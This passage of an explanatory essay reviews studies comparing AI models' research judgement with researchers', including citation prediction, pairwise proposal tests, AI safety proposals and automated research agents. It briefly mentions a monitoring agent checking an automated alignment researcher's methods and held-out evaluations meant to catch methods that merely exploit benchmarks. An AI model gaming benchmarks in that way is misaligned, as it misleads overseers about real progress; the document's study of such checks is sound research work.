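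The older model still scored higher than the editors' majority vote, so most of what it had learned still applied. If standards have only risen, a developer could correct for this by adjusting how often the model uses each label. A change in which topics matter would be harder to fix, and a single accuracy figure can't show how much of the loss came from each change.

Regular retraining would help with both problems, but it could create another. If editors start to follow a model's advice, the model will later be retrained partly on decisions it influenced. Its accuracy at predicting decisions could then rise even if the journals' choices were getting worse.

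### Learning one researcher's taste

Community records average over people who want different things, but a model of one person has very little data to learn from. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that needs only 15 choices from each researcher.

The method first has a language model, GPT-5.5, score every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores are the same whoever is choosing. To predict a choice between proposals A and B, it subtracts B's scores from A's and combines the six differences *x*₁ to *x*₆:

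*U* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₆*x*₆ + adjustments from rules

If *U* is positive, it predicts A. The weights *w* describe how much each criterion counts, and the rules cover cases where a criterion counts more or less than usual.

Suppose A leads by two points on generality, B leads by two on novelty, and they tie on everything else. For a researcher who weights generality at 0.5 and novelty at 0.3, *U* is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the prediction is A. For another researcher who gives the proposals the same scores and generality the same weight, but weights novelty at 0.6, *U* is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the prediction is B.

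The method starts from weights and rules meant to represent the field, then adjusts them to fit the researcher's 15 choices. It adds a personal rule only if the rule corrects at least one mistake on those choices and causes no new ones. To test this adjustment, it leaves out each choice in turn and predicts it from the other 14.

Fan and colleagues also use hindsight to improve the scoring and the general rules. During training, a second model receives information about what followed each proposal, including the results, later papers and citations. It uses this to diagnose why the first model misjudged a proposal and to rewrite the instructions. One revised instruction reserves the top novelty score for a new building block and gives a new arrangement of known methods one point less. A separate check rejects any instruction that reveals how a particular proposal turned out, and Fan and colleagues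 keep a revision only if it improves results on other proposals. The final system receives only the proposal and the literature available at the time.

This is a clever way to handle outcomes that arrive late, because a lesson drawn from old projects can apply to a new one whose outcome nobody knows. The lessons can also make some scores less accurate. On a test proposal for a quantum optimisation method, the new instructions corrected the novelty score but lowered a generality score that had been right.

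Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 choices for the system to learn from and ten more to test it. A prediction had to be right with the options in both orders, and choices that researchers felt sure about counted for more. The full method scored 0.693, the best competing method scored 0.642, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.479 with the 15 choices in its prompt.

However, the version with no personal information scored 0.680. The 15 personal choices therefore added 0.013, or about one of the 70 test comparisons. Nearly all of the method's success with these seven people came from what it had learned about researchers' preferences in general. In another experiment with a smaller model, the score rose from 0.538 with no personal choices to 0.613 with all 15, but it was higher with 13, at 0.648. With so few people, differences of this size may be mostly noise.

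Fan and colleagues' best evidence for individual taste comes from two researchers who judged the same ten test comparisons and disagreed on five. The general version gives everyone the same ranking, so it could not match both researchers on any of those five. The personal version matched both on three. Of the ten comparisons, it raised the number predicted correctly from four to eight for one researcher but lowered it from seven to six for the other. The average over all seven people hardly changed, so the personal version can't have helped the other five much.

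Three language models read each pair of proposals together with the later evidence and voted on which was the better direction. The method learned the general picture from those votes, so that picture didn't come directly from the quantum community either. When Fan and colleagues started from Tong and colleagues' citation judge instead, the final score fell to 0.644. GPT-5.5's memory may also have raised the score, because Fan and colleagues reconstructed the proposals from published papers and could not rule out that its training data included how the work had turned out.

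A trial compared Fan and colleagues' personal method with GPT-5.5, which had each person's history in its prompt. The trial used the choices of 20 researchers from quantum science, computer science, statistics and medicine instead of a fixed set of test answers. The researchers browsed proposals without knowing which method had ranked them. When the methods disagreed about two proposals and the researcher showed more interest in one, by opening, refining or adopting it, the personal method had ranked that one higher 68.4% of the time. This shows that the method can find ideas people like, but nobody yet knows whether those ideas make better projects.

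The battery supervisor could make 15 comparisons in an afternoon, which would be enough data to try this with her. But the method uses only the proposals, so any choice that depends on the student or on what rival groups are doing will appear inconsistent.

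## How models' research choices compare with those of researchers

The argument concludes that present training methods cannot produce experienced judgement. Several groups have tested this directly by giving language models the kinds of choices that researchers make. Their studies use three measures: agreement with people, meaning that the model chooses what researchers chose; preference by judges, meaning that someone who compares the model's choice with a researcher's thinks the model's is better; and success when tried, meaning that the choice leads to a good result once somebody carries it out. A model that never agreed with the battery supervisor could still pick projects that succeeded as often as the supervisor's.

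### Proposals from a frozen literature

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely language models' research proposals agreed with the work of whole research communities. It covered machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. For each area, the researchers collected between 30,264 and 94,674 papers published up to the end of 2025. Language models searched these papers and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The researchers then compared the proposals with the 1,136 to 5,188 papers that each community published between January and August 2026.

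The first comparison concerns what the proposals cite. The similarity between a proposal and a paper is

*J* = (works that both cite) / (works that at least one of them cites)

If a proposal and a paper each cite 20 works and have five in common, they cite 35 different works between them, so *J* is 5/35, or 0.14. Zhong and colleagues averaged the similarity between each proposal and its closest paper, and then between each paper and its closest proposal. They combined the two averages into a score that is high only if both are high. A model that cited the same famous works in every proposal could do well on the first average but would do badly on the second.

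The human baseline comes from comparing each 2026 paper with the other 2026 papers in the same way. The papers scored only 16% to 21%, depending on the area, because even researchers in the same field draw on quite different literature. On average, the models reached about 26% of the human baseline.

The second comparison concerns ideas. A language model summarised every document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each 2026 paper, a search found the five most similar proposals, and a judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, decided under each heading whether any of them matched. One paper concerns models that keep many specialised parts, called experts, and lose time fetching the ones they need. Its method retrains the component that selects experts to favour recently used ones. One proposal had the same problem and motivation but left the model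 unchanged and tried to predict which experts it would need next. It therefore matched the paper under those two headings but not under approach or research plan.

Rare matches count for more. If a share *p* of the 2026 papers match another 2026 paper under a heading, that heading has a weight of −log₂ *p*. The table gives the figures for machine-learning systems, where the two models worked from assigned topics. It leaves out the type of contribution, which has almost no weight because nearly every paper matches another under that heading.

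| Heading | Matched by another 2026 paper | Weight | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 1.8 | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 1.2 | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 4.6 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 3.8 | 0.9% | under 0.1% |

Approach and plan make up nearly three quarters of the weight, so the score mostly measures whether a model chooses the same method as a published paper. The human level is between 10.5% and 13.9%, and the models averaged 18% of that level.

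Zhong and colleagues conclude that models can find the directions a community works on but rarely turn them into the approaches it pursues. They base the first claim on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which covered nearly all the tasks and methods in the automated-research papers, and about half of the combinations, when it had a topic and could read other agents' proposals. But these are broad labels, such as "scientific hypothesis generation". In the table, the same model matched fewer than 2% of the specific problems in the machine-learning systems papers, compared with 28% for other researchers. The battery supervisor has to choose a specific problem, so these results don't suggest that such models already choose problems well.

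The human level is also a demanding standard. Authors could read each other's work as it appeared during 2026, while the models' library stopped in December 2025. If a group published two related papers in one year, those papers could match each other. Each paper had thousands of other papers to match, whereas the models usually had 300 proposals per test. To check the effect of this difference, Zhong and colleagues had two models write up to 17 times as many proposals. The scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

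### Which models took part

Zhong and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 4 Scout, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, K2 Horizon 375B A23B, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Several are small, cheap models, and none is a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The study therefore can't show how closely the strongest models of 2026 would follow a research community.

Newer models did not match the community's choices more closely. Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, which finished training before 2026, reached 26% of the human level on ideas, while the four models released in 2026 reached 14%. The newer models were therefore unlikely to be repeating 2026 papers from their training data. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six, matched the most ideas, but experts rated its proposals lowest. Vague proposals may match more papers than precise ones.

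Giving the models more information about their field didn't help much either. In one version of the test, the prompt listed the area's most common tasks and methods, with the number of papers that used each. This is roughly what the supervisor knows when she says that the conductivity work feels crowded. This version came last of the four on citations in 19 of 24 comparisons. Information about which topics are crowded is evidently not enough, at least for these models, to make their choices match the field's.

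### What expert reviewers thought of the proposals

A proposal that matches no published paper might be a good idea that nobody has tried. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked 11 experienced reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without telling them which were which. Two reviewers scored each document after reading its title, abstract and summary. The table shows their scores converted to a scale from 0 to 100, except in the last row.

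| | 2026 papers | All proposals | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 51.0 | 13.5 |
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 75.0 | 30.2 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 63.5 | 17.7 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 67.2 | 55.5 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 61.7 | 35.9 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 | 46.9 | 22.5 |
| Reviews that called it AI-generated | 39% | 86% | 88% | 81% |

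The proposals scored only 4 points lower than the papers on presentation but 20 points lower on expected success. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best overall rating of the six models, though the sample contained only 16 of its proposals. These scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success.

Half the proposals resembled a 2026 paper, sometimes only in the problem they addressed, and half had no counterpart. On expected success, the proposals that resembled a paper trailed the papers by 15 points, while the others trailed by 26. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than opportunities the field overlooked. But reviewers' overall ratings of the two groups were almost the same, at 39.2 and 37.9.

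The comparison on expected success is also unfair to the models. The researchers had already done the work, and abstracts normally report results, so reviewers could often see that an approach had worked. Projects that failed are less likely to become papers. The models' proposals were only plans. Reviewers also recognised most of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have affected the scores. Nobody carried out the proposals, so "expected success" still measures judges' preferences.

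### Choosing what a project should do next

Trehan and Chopra, of the research group Lossfunk, had models choose between two research directions instead of writing their own. *TastyBench* (2025), by Mahajan and two co-authors, had scored judge models on citation velocity, the rate at which papers gather citations. Trehan and Chopra think such measures reflect prestige more than quality, so they scored models on agreement with a project's authors.

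One study took 19 machine-learning papers from December 2025 to February 2026 and extracted each project's goal, main results and plans for future work. It used these to make 80 pairs of research directions, each with one that a project's authors had recommended and one from a similar paper. In one pair, the project had trained models to answer biomedical questions by searching the literature. Its authors wanted to add tools for following citations and judging sources, and the alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the model's decisions.

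Trehan and Chopra showed eight models every pair in both orders, and counted a model as agreeing with the authors only if it picked the authors' option both times. Guessing would score 25%, and the models scored between 45.0% and 67.5%. In a pilot, ten people answered 95 questions about 23 of the pairs and chose the authors' option 61.1% of the time, but each person saw a pair in only one order, so guessing would have scored 50%.

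The two sets of results can be put on the same scale. When a model's choice depends on the order of the options, it picks the authors' option in one of the two orders. The share of single answers that match the authors' choice is therefore the share of cases with full agreement plus half the share of order-dependent cases. The table gives this figure for five of the eight models.

| Who or what chose | Authors' option in both orders | Choice depended on order | Share of single answers matching the authors |
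|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 17.5% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 13.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 18.8% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 12.5% | 63.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| People, on 23 pairs | – | – | 61.1% |
| A rule that picks the option closest to the project description | 80.0% | 0% | 80.0% |

On this scale, six of the eight models agreed with the authors more often than the people did, some slightly and some considerably. The comparison is rough because the people saw fewer pairs and could decline to answer. They were also not especially experienced, with a median of three years in machine learning, and six of the ten had no degree above a bachelor's. The pilot shows that the authors' choices are hard for people to predict, but it did not test how well a supervisor with twenty years in the field would predict them.

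The last row of the table shows a weakness in the test. Trehan and Chopra used a program that compares the meaning of texts to measure how similar each option was to the project description. The authors' option was the more similar one in 64 of the 80 pairs. A rule that always chose the more similar option would have beaten every model and the people without weighing the merits of either direction, so a high score on this test would not prove good judgement.

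The models do not seem to have relied much on similarity as a shortcut. They firmly preferred the other option to the authors', in both orders, 169 times. The authors' option was the more similar one in 77% of these cases, close to its share of all the pairs. If the models had relied on similarity, most of these disagreements would have occurred in the 16 pairs where the other option was more similar.

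Some of the disagreements look reasonable. One project built a team of AI agents that passed each task to the right specialist 90% of the time. The authors planned to connect it more closely to scientific computing systems. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred to make the agents more reliable over long tasks first, because a ten-step task would succeed only about 35% of the time if each step succeeded 90% of the time. When Trehan and Chopra asked it to predict what the authors would do, it switched to the closer connection with computing systems. It could tell the authors' preference from its own, so its first answer shouldn't count as an error.

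Such switches were rare, though. Across seven of the models, asking them to predict the authors' choice turned only 7% of firm disagreements into agreement and left 73% unchanged. The models also shared many preferences. At least four of the eight firmly rejected the authors' direction in 24 of the 80 pairs. The alternative may have been better in some of those pairs, or the models may have picked up a common habit in training, but we can't tell which from their agreement with authors.

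### Judging proposals in AI safety

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, measured agreement with experienced researchers more carefully. The study, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, concerns AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores.

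Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other two researchers 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. When a researcher felt strongly confident, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after. It rose to 83% when Baig and colleagues also required the proposals' scores to differ by at least two points, but this left only 18 pairs of proposals. To get a larger set, they added pairs of proposals for different questions.

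The final test contains 92 pairs that passed these filters. Other researchers agreed with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Guessing would average 50%, but with 92 independent pairs it would often score between about 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result is at the edge of what a guessing model might get. The real range is wider because the same proposal can appear in up to ten pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

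The 77% applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher saw a clear difference, so it does not show that safety researchers can usually tell which of two proposals is better. Anthropic justifies the selection on the grounds that a test of such hard-to-check work has to use human judgement as its standard, and that people often disagree. On ordinary pairs, researchers predicted each other's preferences little better than the models did. But the models' failure is most informative on the selected pairs, because experts mostly agreed on them and nearly all the models did no better than chance.

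From recordings of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of disagreements to different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and 21% to different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. In another 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. The researchers could explain many of their reasons when a colleague challenged them. This weakens the idea that most of this kind of judgement cannot be put into words, though 19% of the disagreements fell into a residual category.

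The models had at least one clear weakness in that they focused on how well a proposal answered the original question, even though they, like the researchers, were instructed in the rubric not to. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' stated justifications seemed to be based mainly on that question, compared with 5% when the proposals came from different questions. Removing the question from the prompt improved agreement with the researchers by 17 percentage points on 18 pairs. Models used in this way may be judging whether a proposal follows instructions instead of judging, as the researchers do, whether the work is worth doing.

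More reasoning effort consistently helped only one model, Fable 5, which rose from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest. This is some evidence against the suggestion that written reasoning interferes with taste. Examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often looked for crude patterns in the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

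### Claude's next step against the researcher's

Anthropic's other measurement seems to give a much more favourable result. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports that Claude proposed a better next step than the researcher in 50% of cases with Opus 4.7 and 60% with Mythos. Anthropic's published figures are slightly different, at 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, and 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

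The comparison uses sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic looked for moments when the researcher chose a direction that sent the work off course before it recovered, and found 129. Each model received the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

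Anthropic says this is not a like-for-like comparison, because it picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. A model can do better than the researcher by suggesting almost anything more sensible than a known mistake. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

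These two results make it possible to estimate how common detours would have to be for Mythos Preview to win overall. If a share *f* of all choices are detours and the rest are strong, its overall rate is

0.64*f* + 0.20(1 − *f*)

This exceeds 50% only if *f* is more than about 68%, and researchers probably don't go wrong that often. The estimate is crude, because many choices are neither detours nor especially strong and the 20% is a rounded figure for several models. But it shows why it would be wrong to conclude that Claude beats researchers 64% of the time.

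The rise from 51% to 64% is more useful, because every model was tested on the same moments. It suggests that newer models are better at avoiding mistakes that skilled people make. However, these figures record a judge's preferences. The judge had evidence that the researcher's path led to a detour, but none about where the model's suggestion would have led, because nobody tried it. The judge was also another version of Claude, which might favour the kind of step that Claude models suggest. The low win rate on the researchers' strong choices makes a simple bias towards Claude less likely, but doesn't rule out smaller biases.

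These choices are also much smaller than the supervisor's. Someone looking for the cause of a crash finds out within hours or days whether a step helped. Anthropic regards the result as an early signal of better research judgement, but a model could become very good at such steps and still be unable to choose well among three thesis projects.

### What happened when people tried the ideas

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang compared research ideas by people and by a language model after the ideas had been carried out. In an earlier study, experts in language processing had rated the model's ideas as more novel without knowing which ideas were whose. In the new study, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper on it, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell further than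 those for the human ideas on every measure, eliminating the model's lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

This is strong evidence that an idea can look better in a proposal than it is. It is also a reason to distrust any test that evaluates only proposals, including the rewards other teams have used to train idea generators. Reviewers still made the final judgement, but they were judging experiments instead of proposals. However, the ideas date from 2024, so the study provides little evidence about the quality of current models' ideas.

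AI agents have done well on a research problem with a numerical measure of success. Anthropic asked a group of them to work on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It measured their success as the share of a gap they closed:

(score reached − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents devised the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves.

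The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two researchers. They could test an idea, read the score and try another, so they didn't need to know in advance which idea would work. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The agents' solution scored well but did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic deploys.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude looked for training methods that would correct unsafe behaviour in another model. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the safety gap it closed on several benchmarks. It excluded methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and a monitoring agent read every method before it ran. Anthropic also tested the methods on evaluations that Claude had not seen during its research, which a method that merely exploited the original benchmarks should fail.

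### Why the results seem to conflict

Differences between models explain only part of the disagreement, because three of these studies tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, and its results differed. It picked the option that a project's authors preferred in about 64% of single answers, did no better than chance at predicting safety researchers' preferences, and beat the researcher's next step 51% of the time.

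One reason is that the studies compare the model with different human baselines. Baig and colleagues kept the pairs on which a researcher was most confident, so the experts' 77% is about as high as human agreement gets on this kind of work. Anthropic's next-step test instead kept moments when a researcher had chosen badly. The same model can therefore fall well short of people in the first test and beat them in the second.

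The clues available to the model also differ between the studies. Two published papers usually differ in topic, style and ambition, which helps a model predict citations or journal tiers. All the safety proposals came from one model, which worked from similar instructions and had already discarded its weaker attempts. They probably look much more alike, so a judge has to rely more on whether the idea would work and whether it matters. The supervisor's shortlist is more like the safety proposals than the published papers.

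In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a co-author distinguishes taste in research that is easy to verify from taste in research that is hard to verify. He points out that benchmarks for the first kind are easier to build and enlarge, and he expects developers to train their models against them. That would explain how agents can excel at closing a measured gap while similar models fail to recognise a good safety proposal. It would also mean that progress on the first kind is weak evidence of progress on the second.

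None of these studies applies all three measures to the same choices. A laboratory could do so by recording the options at each decision, asking both the model and the researcher to choose, and having blind judges compare the choices. When the choices differed, the laboratory would carry out both. It would take about 200 disagreements, and therefore 400 experiments, to distinguish a model that picks the better option 60% of the time from one that picks it 50% of the time. A machine-learning group whose experiments run overnight could manage that within a year, but if each experiment were a doctoral project in battery chemistry, the comparison would require 400 students.

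## Whether a machine could take part in a community instead of reading its records

Most of the models in these experiments learned from researchers' records, such as papers, citations and journal decisions. Someone who believes premise 2 could accept all of the results, because the strongest form of the premise is that judgement comes from membership of a community, which no archive can provide. On that view, a model that correctly predicts journal tiers would have learned the members' past decisions without learning how to decide the next case.

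Membership in a research community involves several things, and a machine might get some of them without being a member. A researcher hears private conversations, tries ideas and sees which ones work, remembers earlier projects, and can spend a week thinking about a choice.

### Access to private records

Collins and Thorne say that language models miss the early talk about new ideas partly because nobody includes them in those conversations. A research group could include one in its own. *MARVEL* (Mukund, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for LIGO staff. The knowledge they need is scattered across decades of logbooks, wikis, meeting minutes and papers, and people often move on to other projects. Practical problems often recur after months or years, and a fix from one site often helps at another.

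MARVEL searches a library for passages by keyword and by meaning. A small language model discards the irrelevant ones, and a larger model writes an answer with references. For harder questions, a slower mode breaks the question into smaller ones, scores the answers and uses more computation on the most promising lines of enquiry.

Mukund and colleagues compared MARVEL with GPT-4o mini on about 900 questions drawn from papers and 700 from detector logbooks. They also used GPT-4o mini to grade the answers from 0 to 1, without identifying which system had written each one. On the questions from papers, MARVEL's standard mode averaged 0.60 and GPT-4o mini 0.73. On the logbook questions, MARVEL averaged 0.36 and GPT-4o mini 0.14. They tested MARVEL's slower mode on a sample of about 300 questions. Both systems averaged 0.73 on the questions from papers, while on the logbook questions MARVEL averaged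 0.52 and GPT-4o mini 0.13.

Access therefore helped most with the material that general models are least likely to know. The grader also gave higher marks for citing evidence, which suits MARVEL's design. But the questions tested whether a system could look something up. Mukund and colleagues removed any that were too open-ended or lacked an objective, verifiable answer. An engineer might use MARVEL to find out how a colleague once fixed a vibration, but the test doesn't show whether it could help her decide which source of noise to work on next.

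The library also contained less private material than a summary by Mukund and colleagues' research institute suggests. The summary describes the technical documents as internal, but according to their paper, the library held about 14,000 publicly accessible LIGO documents, public logbook entries, doctoral theses and ten years of papers that mention LIGO. It did not include the messages and meetings that matter most to Collins and Thorne.

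A group could record its meetings too, though people may speak less frankly when they know a machine is listening. The laser builders who volunteered nothing to visitors would have had the same reasons to hold back in front of a recorder. Collins and Thorne think models may soon be able to learn from speech, but warn that this "would be a dangerous development". Expert groups control who joins the conversation, and developers would find it hard to limit a constant flow of speech in a similar way.

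Collins and Thorne also see an opportunity for researchers to run experiments on a model's socialisation that would be unethical on people. For example, a developer could give one copy of a model a year of a laboratory's meetings and another only the laboratory's papers, then ask both to choose between new proposals. If the first copy chose no better, the meetings would have added little to its judgement.

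### Learning from its own experiments

The essay *You can't skip exploration* points out that people usually learn more by doing research than by reading or talking about it. It suggests that machines could also learn by doing, with the advantage that copies of a model can share what they observe. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this with research on language models.

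They set two tasks: to improve on GRPO as a way of training a small model to solve maths problems, and to train a different small model faster. A language model proposed ideas in ordinary English, which could be anything from new settings to a new algorithm. An automated system turned each idea into code, ran the experiment and returned a score.

In one version, the model saw earlier ideas and their scores before each round. It combined the successful ideas and proposed new ones. The table shows the best results within ten rounds.

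| Problem | Starting method | Best method the models found | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on maths problems after training | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train a model to a set standard | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The models slightly beat the best student from a Stanford course on the maths problem, but on the training problem they took about nine times as long as the human record, which came from a public contest.

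This search used a fast metric and left the models unchanged. To find out whether a model could learn from its experience, Si and colleagues also used the scores as rewards to train Qwen3-30B. On the maths problem, they tested 256 ideas in each round and scored those that failed to run as zero. The average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round did not get better.

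The model had learned to propose safe ideas. On the other problem, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round were versions of two simple changes: replacing one standard component with a similar one, and averaging recent versions of the model. By the last round, 119 of the 128 ideas were versions of these changes. The model also reasoned less before each proposal. Si and colleagues think this was because longer reasoning tended to produce complicated ideas that failed to run.

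GRPO encourages this because it favours kinds of idea with a good average score. Suppose a simple kind always runs and scores 0.49, while an ambitious kind scores 0.60 when it runs but fails to run 60% of the time. The ambitious kind averages only 0.24, so training makes it rarer. Yet a researcher may need only one idea that works, and eight ambitious ideas would include at least one that runs 98% of the time (1 − 0.6⁸).

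A research community has some protection against repetitive ideas, because scientists get little credit for repeating a colleague's. Si and colleagues tried to imitate this incentive by penalising ideas that resembled each other, but stopped after seeing no clear gain in the early rounds.

They also trained the model on only one question for each problem, so the experiment doesn't show whether experience with one problem improves choices on another. And this kind of learning needs fast experiments. Over 68 rounds, the model received scores for about 8,700 ideas, each from a training run of no more than 25 minutes. A machine in the battery supervisor's laboratory would have to wait at least as long as she does for the results of its projects.

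### Remembering earlier projects

A scientist can draw on her whole career when she judges a new project. A physics blog post, 4gravitons' *What AI Physicists Are Missing and What They Aren’t* (2026), objects that a language model by default loses its past work at the start of each session. Users get round this by keeping notes and documents for the model to read, but the post argues that nothing of this kind is yet nearly as broad or powerful as human memory.

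A reader replied that programmers put too much effort into making old chats searchable. The reader thought a clearly organised project with automated tests and good documentation already gives a new agent what it needs, just as it helps a new colleague.

They may be right about different kinds of knowledge. An agent can learn from documentation how to run an instrument. But a note contains only what its writer put into words, so a model that remembers its projects through notes will not retain any tacit knowledge it gained while working on them.

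A developer could instead keep the raw record of what the model tried and how it turned out. Si and colleagues' search did this by putting earlier ideas and their scores in the prompt. Over the first three rounds, GPT-5 found better ideas this way than in the same number of independent attempts. So models can already use their experience within a project. Carrying it over to a different project is harder, and Si and colleagues didn't test this because they searched for solutions to their two problems separately.

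Further training could store lessons that no note contains, but they would not stay useful forever. *You can't skip exploration* compares research taste to capital that loses value as a field moves on. Suppose a researcher gains 10 units of useful experience each year, while a share *d* of her total goes out of date. Her total will level off at 10/*d*, which is 100 units if she loses 10% a year and 20 if she loses half. After five years, 59% of her original experience would still be useful at the slower rate and 3% at the faster one.

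A perfect memory would not prevent this, because the machine could eventually learn little about new projects from the old ones it remembered. Forgetting between sessions is a weakness of present systems, but any possible machine would need fresh experience, as people do.

### Thinking for longer

A machine with weak intuition might make up for it by thinking much longer than a person can. This possibility bears on a 2025 exchange on the online forum LessWrong about *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems take over AI research and greatly accelerate it. *AI 2027* argued that a system with excellent judgement about experiments could more than double the pace of progress even if it ran them no faster than people do. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* replied that choosing better experiments is an advanced skill, which will probably emerge well after the ability to run them, and that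 there was very little data on how far models had to go.

Eli Lifland, who worked on the forecast, answered that research taste is the key skill and applies fairly broadly across fields, though expertise in the field helps. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* collects the replies. One commenter guessed that much better taste, together with perfect implementation, could make the same amount of computing more than 100 times as useful. The best employee at an AI company may use computing ten times as well as the median one. A system ahead of the best employee by twice that gap would use it 10 × 10 = 100 times as well as that employee.

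The commenter admitted that this extrapolation was naive, and it doesn't explain how a machine would acquire such taste. The post's author withdrew some objections but still doubted that models would progress quickly on messy tasks and tasks without easily verifiable rewards.

*You can't skip exploration* describes research as depending on how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each one and how well they choose them. Choosing well takes both planning and taste, and taste comes from experience in the field. A machine with poor taste could compensate by running more experiments, learning more from each or planning for longer. *My Research Process* advises human researchers to get more data, ideally from a mentor, and make better use of it.

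Planning for longer has a limit. Suppose a model picks the better of two projects 60% of the time and judges the same pair 101 times. If its mistakes were independent, the majority verdict would be right about 98% of the time. But if it is wrong because it doesn't know that two larger groups have nearly finished the same work, it would probably make the same mistake every time.

More thought can help a model correct careless errors and work out what follows from facts it already has, for example, that LIGO could not detect a signal at 4 hertz. But it can't replace an observation that the model needs and can't infer. *You can't skip exploration* argues that even the best reasoner would have to run experiments, although a good simulation could replace some of them. This limit applies to any machine. Baig and colleagues found that present models also don't always benefit from extra thought,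 even when they have the same proposals as the experts.

### Answering for a choice

Even a machine with all these advantages might lack the stake that members have in the results of their advice. If the supervisor assigns a hopeless project, her student loses years and her colleagues trust her less. A language model loses nothing when it gives bad advice, and its developer may well replace it before a four-year project ends.

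Accountability gives people a reason to be careful and helps their colleagues learn whose judgement to trust. Developers can already train a model to avoid mistakes without making it suffer for them. Present systems lack a track record, but a laboratory could build one by recording a model's recommendations and comparing them with the results, as long as it kept the same system for long enough.

We can ask of any possible machine whether it could deserve blame or owe the student an apology. However, a machine might be able to choose good projects even if it could do neither. The laboratory could hold the person who accepted the machine's advice responsible, as it would if she had relied on a computer simulation.

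### Helping to set the standard

Members of a community also help decide what counts as good work. If the supervisor and her colleagues start asking every applicant how an electrolyte will be manufactured, students will begin to plan for manufacturing and reviewers will begin to expect it. A model could predict these changes without having helped to bring them about.

This objection applies to any machine, however capable, whose opinions the community ignores. But it concerns the machine's standing more than its judgement, and people can choose to give it standing, or may do so without meaning to. If editors routinely follow a model's advice, that advice already affects their journals' standards.

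Greater use of machines could also make it harder for communities to recognise and train their members. Collins and Thorne argue that even papers nobody reads have a purpose, because peer-reviewed publications help to establish who belongs to a group of experts and who gets its jobs. If a model can write a publishable paper in an afternoon, publication will be weaker evidence that the author has served an apprenticeship.

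4gravitons also argues that the main purpose of a student project is to train the student, who becomes an expert by struggling through mistakes. If the supervisor gives the degradation project to a machine, she may get the results sooner, but nobody will have learned from doing the work. More capable machines would make this worse, because she would have even less reason to give such projects to students.

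### Departing from the consensus

Good judgement sometimes means disagreeing with the community. This will be hard for a model trained to predict citations or reviewers' scores, however large it is, because its reward depends on agreeing with the field.

A model that learns from experiments does not have to agree with anyone. In Si and colleagues' search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that GRPO worked better on their maths problem without two of its standard parts, and it reached 69.4% by adjusting the settings of this simpler method. The objection is therefore strong against training on a community's verdicts, but it doesn't apply to every machine.

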